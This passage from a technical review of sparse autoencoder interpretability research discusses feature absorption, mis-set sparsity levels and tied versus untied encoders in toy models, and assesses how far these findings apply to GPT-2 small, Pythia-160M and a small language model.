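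The basic version has four features at right angles in 50 dimensions, so they don't interfere with each other. Feature 0 is active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, and every feature has value 1 when active. The autoencoder has four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features were independent, it recovered all four, and its encoder and decoder directions both matched the feature directions.

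Chanin then let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was also active, and kept its overall frequency at 5%. The latents for features 2 and 3 stayed correct. The other two fired as follows:

| Active features | Latent for feature 0 | Latent for feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 0 only | 0.99 | 0 |
| Features 0 and 1 | 0 | 1.42 |

The first latent's decoder direction still matches feature 0 perfectly, but its encoder now switches the latent off whenever feature 1 is present. The second latent's decoder direction has absorbed feature 0 and points halfway between the two features. This is the same solution as in the earlier example with the columns g and s. Latents along the true directions would need an average total activation of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 for these two features. The absorbed version needs 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27, which is 10% less, and it reconstructs every input equally well.

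This saving disappears if feature 1 often occurs by itself. Reconstructing feature 1 from a latent that points halfway between the two features would require subtracting some of feature 0, and latents can only add. Even the best reconstruction from that latent would leave half of the activation's squared length unexplained.

How often the features must occur together for absorption to happen depends on the penalty. In another version of the experiment, feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of its appearances. With a penalty coefficient of 0.005, the general latent fired at 0.61 when both features were active, compared with 1.00 for feature 0 alone. With a coefficient of 0.02, it didn't fire at all when both were active. At this higher coefficient, the absorbing latent fired at 0.70 when feature 1 appeared alone, so the reconstruction contained about half of feature 1 and an equal amount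 of feature 0, which was absent. This solution increased the error on rare inputs but lowered the penalty on common ones.

Absorption can also be partial. If feature 0 varies in strength, a single latent with a fixed direction can't reproduce the changing proportions of the two features. Chanin gave feature 0 a standard deviation of 0.1 and found that the general latent then made a small correction when both features were present. It fired at 0.20 when both had value 1, compared with 1.14 when feature 0 had value 1 alone. When both were present but feature 0 was only 0.75, it did not fire. A test that counts only cases where the general latent doesn't fire would therefore miss partial absorption.

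To add interference, Chanin placed ten features in nine dimensions and made their directions as close to perpendicular as possible, which left overlaps of about 0.1 in size. Feature 0 was again active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5%, and feature 1 was active only when feature 0 was. Absorption occurred as before. The general latent's encoder direction also became noticeably better at cancelling the eight unrelated features, which keeps them from interfering with the latent's firing pattern, including its failure to fire when feature 1 is active.

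Tying the weights removed the absorption in both versions, and in the second the autoencoder recovered all ten directions correctly. Reconstruction error had been zero without superposition, but with superposition tying the weights introduced some, because tied latents can't cancel interference. The error was small at a packing ratio of only 1.1, and it would be larger in a layer as crowded as Bal's. Tied weights also failed to prevent absorption in some later tests, as described above.

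### Why nested features are unstable

Chanin's result doesn't depend on the particular frequencies. It follows from Dorrell's condition for optimal dictionaries, which applies to every pair of latents and constrains the angle θ between their decoder directions. If one latent is shifted to have mean 0 over all inputs and then scaled to have minimum −1, −cos θ must lie within the range of its values on the inputs where the other latent is off.

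Suppose the two latents follow Chanin's nested features exactly. Whenever feature 0 is off, feature 1 is off too, so the rescaled value is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two directions would have to be identical. Any other angle, including the right angle Chanin used, is unstable.

The absorbed latents pass the test. When the general latent is off, the absorbing latent is sometimes off and sometimes on, and its rescaled values range from −1 to 19. When the absorbing latent is off, the general latent's rescaled values range from −1 to 4. The decoder directions are 45 degrees apart, so −cos θ is −0.71, which lies within both ranges.

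Sparse independent features pass because each takes its full range of values while the other is off. Mutually exclusive categories usually pass too, which is why Dorrell treats absorption as a variant of feature splitting. In splitting, a broad latent breaks up into narrower ones, such as "dog" into one latent per breed. Absorption also produces breed latents but keeps another for dogs outside those breeds, and this one looks like a general "dog" latent with exceptions.

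Dorrell's analysis covers the L1 penalty, and a lemma in *C²R* (2026) extends the conclusion to TopK. The lemma states that both methods strictly favour splitting and absorption over the correct decomposition when reconstruction is equally good. With TopK, an absorbed pair uses one of the k active latents instead of two, which frees one for another feature. The freed latent is most valuable when an input has more than k active features.

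### When L0 is too low

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that a shortage of places can cause problems even when features are only moderately correlated, not nested. They too chose the feature directions themselves. Most of their autoencoders use BatchTopK, which allows fractional values of L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest example has five features at right angles in 20 dimensions, each active on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of feature 0. When the correlations were negative, they picked up a negative component of feature 0. With no correlation, the latents did not mix features. The autoencoder with an L0 of 1.8 started at the correct solution,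 so training moved its latents away from the true directions.

Autoencoders can learn the wrong directions because doing so lowers the loss. A larger test used 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average, and compared two autoencoders with an L0 of 5. The mean squared error was 4.88 for the autoencoder given the true directions and 2.73 for the one that learned its own. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and the correct dictionary would look worse on such a plot.

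A theorem in the same paper covers two features at right angles and an autoencoder with two tied latents, no biases and only one latent active per input. If the features ever occur together, the autoencoder with the lowest expected error mixes them. In the worked example, feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur together on another 40%, and feature 2 never occurs alone. With the true directions, the autoencoder loses feature 2 on every joint input, for an average error of 0.40. If only the first latent can turn, the lowest error is 0.15, with that latent about 32 degrees from feature 1. If both can turn, the error falls to zero, with one latent on feature 1 and the other halfway between the two features. This is Chanin's absorbed solution again, because feature 2 is nested inside feature 1.

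The theorem also applies to independent features, because they sometimes occur together, but the five-feature autoencoder did not mix uncorrelated features. This is probably because of the decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out. A bias can supply the average contribution of features that have no latent of their own, but it is the same for every input, so it can't match a contribution that depends on which other features are active.

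Setting L0 too high also did damage, but less than setting it too low. In the test with 50 features, an L0 of 18 left many latents correct, while an L0 of 5 affected all of them. An autoencoder that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually came down to 11 still learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many wrong ones, presumably because the mixed directions it had learned early were hard to unlearn.

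Superposition doesn't seem to change the effect of a wrong L0. The earlier test with 50 features in 40 dimensions used the same kind of correlated features, and the decoder directions overlapped least near the true L0. This evidence is indirect, because for that test Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report how much the learned directions overlap with each other, not how well they match the true ones. A five-feature test with slightly overlapping directions provides more direct evidence. At an L0 of 1.9, the latents mixed features according to the sign of the correlation, as they had without overlap.

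Bal's experiments don't test the warning about low L0, because their features were independent and even the smallest k, 4, was well above the average of 1.1 stored features per input.

### Does the objective or the training cause the errors?

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, traces several of these failures to the sparse-reconstruction objective. It analyses the loss over the whole distribution of inputs, which removes any effect of limited data, and examines how much of the unreconstructed input would exceed the sparsity threshold along a given direction. Merging and splitting follow directly from the objective. Absorption develops in steps because each direction already in use changes what is left for the others to reconstruct. For the same reason, different random starts can lead to different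 dictionaries.

The paper also proves that recovering a feature's direction does not in general imply recovering its pattern of activation, or vice versa. Chanin's general latent, for example, has a perfect decoder direction but does not activate on a fifth of the inputs that contain its feature. The two kinds of recovery coincide when inputs with a single dominant feature are common enough, or when the network has learned a regular simplex such as the triangle. A one-ReLU encoder may also be unable to compute which inputs would activate a latent in the best code.

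*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* proves the more favourable result that, under conditions that include feature sparsity, the lowest possible loss corresponds to correct recovery. The two papers are compatible because very sparse independent features mostly occur alone. But greater sparsity doesn't separate nested features, because however rare "labrador" becomes, it never occurs without "dog".

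Training won't necessarily find the absorbed solution, even if that solution has a low loss. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) looked for the point at which nesting turns recovery into merging, but found neither recovery nor merging. The data had 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions, and up to about eight were active at once. Plascencia grouped the features into 128 pairs and varied the share of nested pairs, in which one feature occurred only with the other, from none to all.

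None of 200 ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty recovered all the features at a cosine of 0.95, and none had a latent that met the definition of a merger. Another 3,300 runs with a faster training method gave the same result, although a third of them had only 128 latents and could not have recovered all the features. In the main runs, the typical best cosine was between 0.47 and 0.73, reconstruction was nearly perfect, and the share of latents active on an input was 10 to 28 times the share of features active. The amount of nesting made almost no difference. Increasing the number of latents from 256 to 512 helped more, but the autoencoders still matched fewer than 4% of the features.

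According to theory, the absorbed pair is the best dictionary for two nested features and an ideal encoder, but the trained autoencoders looked different. Plascencia lists several possible reasons, including the encoder, the larger number of features, the finite data and the course of training. The experiment can't separate their effects.

The penalties may also have been too weak. After adjusting for the different loss formula and the larger feature values, the strongest of the five corresponds to roughly λ = 0.007 in the Conjecture test, less than half the weakest penalty that worked well there. But the autoencoders matched the true features less well at the strongest penalty than at the second-strongest, so an even stronger one might not have helped. Either way, few latents in these autoencoders came close enough to a general feature to develop a hole. The lack of mergers is therefore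 weak evidence against absorption in autoencoders that find most of their features, like the ones Chanin trained.

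## How far do the results apply to language models?

The toy results that follow from geometry alone should also hold in language models, and experiments on small language models support some of them. The recovery rates probably don't apply to language models, because they depend on inputs much simpler than text. Nobody can measure the same rates in a language model without knowing its true features.

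### A silent latent in GPT-2 small

Bal repeated the test for silent latents on GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, using an autoencoder that other researchers had published. According to *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, the autoencoder has about 25,000 latents for 768 dimensions, an L1 penalty and untied weights. At the layer Bal chose, an average of about 65 latents are active per token, and the reconstruction explains 92.6% of the variance.

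Without a list of the language model's true features, Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts, ranging from geography and the natural sciences to beekeeping and glassblowing. Each concept had eight prompts that contained it and eight that didn't. Bal recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and used the difference between the two groups' averages as the concept's direction. Because this direction is only an estimate, Bal lowered the cosine similarity required for a match from 0.90 to 0.5.

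Seven of the 83 concepts had a latent above the threshold, and one of those seven latents never fired for its concept. Bal reports this as 14% and warns against comparing it with the rates from the toy models. Seven latents are too few to estimate a rate precisely, since the exact 95% confidence interval for 1 in 7 runs from about 0.4% to 58%.

The evidence that this latent is silent is also weaker than in the toy network, because it comes from only eight prompts, while Bal used 500 inputs per feature in the toy network. A latent that fires on 30% of a concept's prompts would not fire on any of the eight about 6% of the time. A latent that fires on the concept's own word would also look silent if that word came before the token where the activation was measured.

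The audited autoencoder has no TopK step, so the latent can't be inactive because other latents had higher activations. It may point in the opposite direction from the concept, as in the toy network's antipodal pairs, or absorption may keep it inactive. Bal doesn't report the sign of the match, which would help distinguish between these two explanations.

Ablation had much less specific effects in GPT-2 than in the toy network. Removing a matched latent changed GPT-2's output for tokens related to its concept a median of 1.63 times as much as for tokens related to the other concepts, compared with a median of 133.8 for the good toy autoencoder. But the two numbers measure different things, because the toy network's output ReLU hides many side effects, and in GPT-2 the change has to pass through several more layers.

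### Why a probe direction is a weak stand-in

A probe direction is a direction estimated from labelled examples. Bal describes it as the weakest part of the audit. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) points out that, under superposition, such a direction may mix the intended concept with correlated factors.

When features are nested, the choice of contrasting prompts can determine which latent looks correct. Suppose "dog" has the column (1, 0) and "labrador" has the column (0, 1). If one set of prompts mentions labradors and the other mentions no animals, the difference between their averages is (1, 1), halfway between the two columns. A latent that has absorbed "dog" points in this direction and scores 1.00, while a latent on the true "labrador" column scores 0.71. If the contrasting prompts mention other breeds instead, the difference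 is (0, 1) and the scores are reversed.

With eight prompts per group, the estimated directions are also noisy. If the typical distance between an activation and its group's average is twice the distance between the two true averages, the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the true one. If it is four times that distance, the cosine similarity is about 0.45, so even a latent that matched the true direction exactly would miss the 0.5 threshold. The 76 concepts without a match may therefore be due to poor estimates as much as to missing latents.

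### Latents that match many concepts

A few latents were each the nearest match for several unrelated concepts. Latent 14149 was nearest for eight, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with cosines of both signs and magnitudes from 0.30 to 0.70. Two other latents were nearest for five concepts each, and another for four. These four latents account for 22 of the 83 concepts, and the same few latents also appeared repeatedly in Bal's smaller batches of 33 and 48 concepts.

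Bal takes this as evidence that the autoencoder has too few separate directions, but allows that the probe directions could be responsible. The second explanation seems more likely. If activations vary much more along one direction than along others, the noise in every small group average will lie mostly along that direction, with a random sign. A latent pointing that way would then match unrelated concepts with both signs. Sun and colleagues found two such latents in an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They point in opposite directions and together cover most of the activations' first principal component, the direction of greatest variance.

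Bal also found more of these shared matches in a batch of 73 concepts that included prompts built from a common template. This suggests the wording of the prompts affects the result. A simple check would be to assign the prompts to two groups at random. If latent 14149 still came up often, its matches would have little to do with the concepts.

### Encoder freedom in Pythia-160M

The toy geometry predicts that an untied encoder can cancel interference while the decoder directions still overlap. Bricken et al. and Nanda had seen encoder and decoder directions differ in language models but hadn't isolated the cause. Costa and Tolooshams ran a more controlled test on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with five kinds of encoder. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on 200 million tokens. About 40 latents were active per token, or 45 with JumpReLU.

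The table gives the share of variance that each autoencoder left unexplained on held-out text.

| Encoder | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, no bias | 11.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% | 10.0% |
| Tied, with a bias | 8.6% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Tied direction, adjustable length | 9.1% | 9.2% | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Tied direction, adjustable length and a bias | 8.5% | 8.4% | 9.0% | 8.5% |
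| Untied, no bias | 8.3% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

Adding a bias to the tied encoder gave more than 80% of the improvement from untying the weights, for every kind of autoencoder tested. Untying also produced more dead latents, up to 17.6% with JumpReLU. So in this model, tying the weights worsens reconstruction only slightly as long as the encoder has a bias. The learned biases were close to the values that would offset the average interference, as the encoder consistency identity predicts. They differed from those values by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 for TopK and BatchTopK, and 0.11 to 0.14 for the other two kinds of autoencoder.

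The encoder also affected the decoder directions. With tied weights and no bias, latents that often fired strongly together had decoder directions that were nearly perpendicular or slightly opposed. With an untied encoder, many of these pairs had positive overlaps, while the products w_i · d_j, which measure how much latent j's contribution affects latent i's reading, stayed near zero. The 60-degree pair behaves the same way.

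This is better evidence for noise cancelling than a low cosine between encoder and decoder directions is, because full absorption can't explain it. Under full absorption, a general latent and the latent that absorbs it never fire together, so they can't be among the pairs that fire together most. Partial absorption could still contribute.

Costa and Tolooshams also measured how much these overlaps add to the squared length of the reconstruction. When both features in the 60-degree pair have value 1, the squared length is 3. Each latent contributes 1, and the overlap contributes the other 1, or a third of the total. In the untied Pythia autoencoders, the sizes of the positive and negative overlaps added up to 40–50% of the squared length, and their net contribution after partly cancelling was 15–25%. With 40 equally strong latents, an average cosine below 0.01 would be enough to produce that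 net contribution. Published autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, trained with different methods, showed the same general pattern.

None of this shows that the decoder directions match Pythia's own features, and separate training runs often produced different directions. In the runs that Costa and Tolooshams repeated with three seeds, the share of latents that matched a latent in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9 was 25% for JumpReLU, 9% for TopK, 6% for BatchTopK and 3% for Matryoshka. By contrast, Bal's toy autoencoder with k = 4 found all 22 stored features with every seed. The Pythia autoencoders may have learned wrong directions or different subsets of a much larger set of true features.

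### Interference in a one-layer language model

Toy networks are a useful guide only if language models also store overlapping features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, looked for signs of this by comparing a toy network with the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues had studied. They treated the entries of W^T W as connections between features. Because the toy network only has to return its input, the useful entries are those on the diagonal, which connect each feature to itself. Most of the others are interference weights, which exist only because the features share dimensions.

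Their toy network represented 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs, in 20 dimensions. For the language model, they looked at each latent's effect on every token in the vocabulary. They expected interference there too, because that effect passes through two layers in superposition. A histogram of the toy network's weights looked much like one for a language model latent that responds to Hebrew text. When they trained a second toy network from a different random start, the useful weights were strong in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated. Bricken and colleagues had seen much the same pattern when comparing two language models.

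The toy network makes the problem look too easy, however. If its columns have length one and spread out evenly, interference weights are about 0.2 in size and useful ones are 1, so a simple cut-off separates them. For the language model's base64 latent, useful and interfering weights overlap in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this with a network that has to compute something:

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

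Here A is a matrix of sparse random connections within eight separate groups of features, and v is a constant. The network had to approximate this function for 128 features using 16 hidden dimensions. It reproduced the overlap in size, but none of the versions tried kept all the desired features once training had converged.

Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* takes the question from toy networks to a small language model. The researchers compared this model with a simpler network, which they had stopped training early because this made it look more like the language model. The match between the two is therefore partly a product of their choices, and they ask readers to treat their claims with low confidence. A latent that mixes two features could also have unexpected connections to tokens, even without interference in the model's weights.

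### What the toy network leaves out

The standard toy network doesn't compute new features from old ones. In a language model, a connection between two different features may be part of a useful calculation, so off-diagonal terms aren't necessarily interference. Computation also affects what counts as a feature. The toy network's output stage reads each input along its own column, whereas later layers of a language model may read the same activation in many ways.

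The toy model's features are independent, and researchers usually make them sparse. Features in text depend on each other because text has topics, grammar and categories within categories. In another toy experiment, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features that never occurred together, and some of the connections between the sets were very large and negative. Co-occurrence therefore changes the geometry of the hidden layer as well as the inputs to the autoencoder.

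Some features of language models aren't sparse. Sun and colleagues studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, including some that track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph. When they removed the space these latents span and trained a new autoencoder, hardly any such latents appeared, so they come from the model's activations. But Sun and colleagues caution that the latents may span the right space without matching the true directions, because they so often fire together. Anders and colleagues saw this in a plane, where latents on the diagonals could replace latents on the true features.

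Language models also have many rare features. In a well-trained autoencoder for GPT-2 small, most latents fire on between one token in 1,000 and one in 100,000, whereas a feature in Bal's toy network is active on one input in 20. The autoencoder that Bal audited was trained on 300 million tokens, so a feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens appears about 3,000 times in its training data. A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens appears about three times, which is too few for an autoencoder to learn it. Firing rates also understate the number of rare features, because they omit features that have no latent.

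Finally, the correct features are rarely known in a language model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studies an exception, latents that fire on only one word or word fragment, which makes it possible to check when they should fire. These latents are concentrated in early layers and provide little evidence about abstract concepts.

Another approach is to test whether latents can control a known fact. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tried to change the country that GPT-2 small associates with a city without changing the continent, and vice versa. Latents from four autoencoders generally did not do as well as the model's own neurons, and all fell far short of directions learned with supervision. A city's country determines its continent, so these facts are nested in the way that causes absorption in toy experiments, but the test doesn't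 establish whether absorption caused the poor results.

### Which toy results rest on geometry?

| Toy result | What it depends on | What to expect in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| A non-negative latent can't represent two opposite features | Geometry | The same limit. Most latents that fire on over 30% of tokens have a near-opposite partner, as Sun and colleagues found |
| One fixed encoder can't remove all interference | More features than dimensions | The same limit, though the remaining errors may be small |
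| An untied encoder tilts away from unevenly spaced neighbours | Geometry and which features occur together | A similar effect, which Costa and Tolooshams observed in Pythia |
| Tied and untied encoders have the same directions | A symmetric network with equally common features | Unlikely to hold |
| TopK recovers every stored feature at k = 4 | Sparse, independent features that often occur alone | No reason to expect complete recovery |
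| Two of 22 matched latents are silent | Antipodal pairs and unsigned matching | A different rate, with absorption as a further cause |

The drop in recovery at larger k depends on the size of the hidden layer, because Bal's autoencoder with k = 13 had more active latents than dimensions. The GPT-2 autoencoder doesn't have this problem, since it has about 65 active latents in 768 dimensions. Its L0 could still be too high or too low, because nobody knows how many features are active on a typical token.
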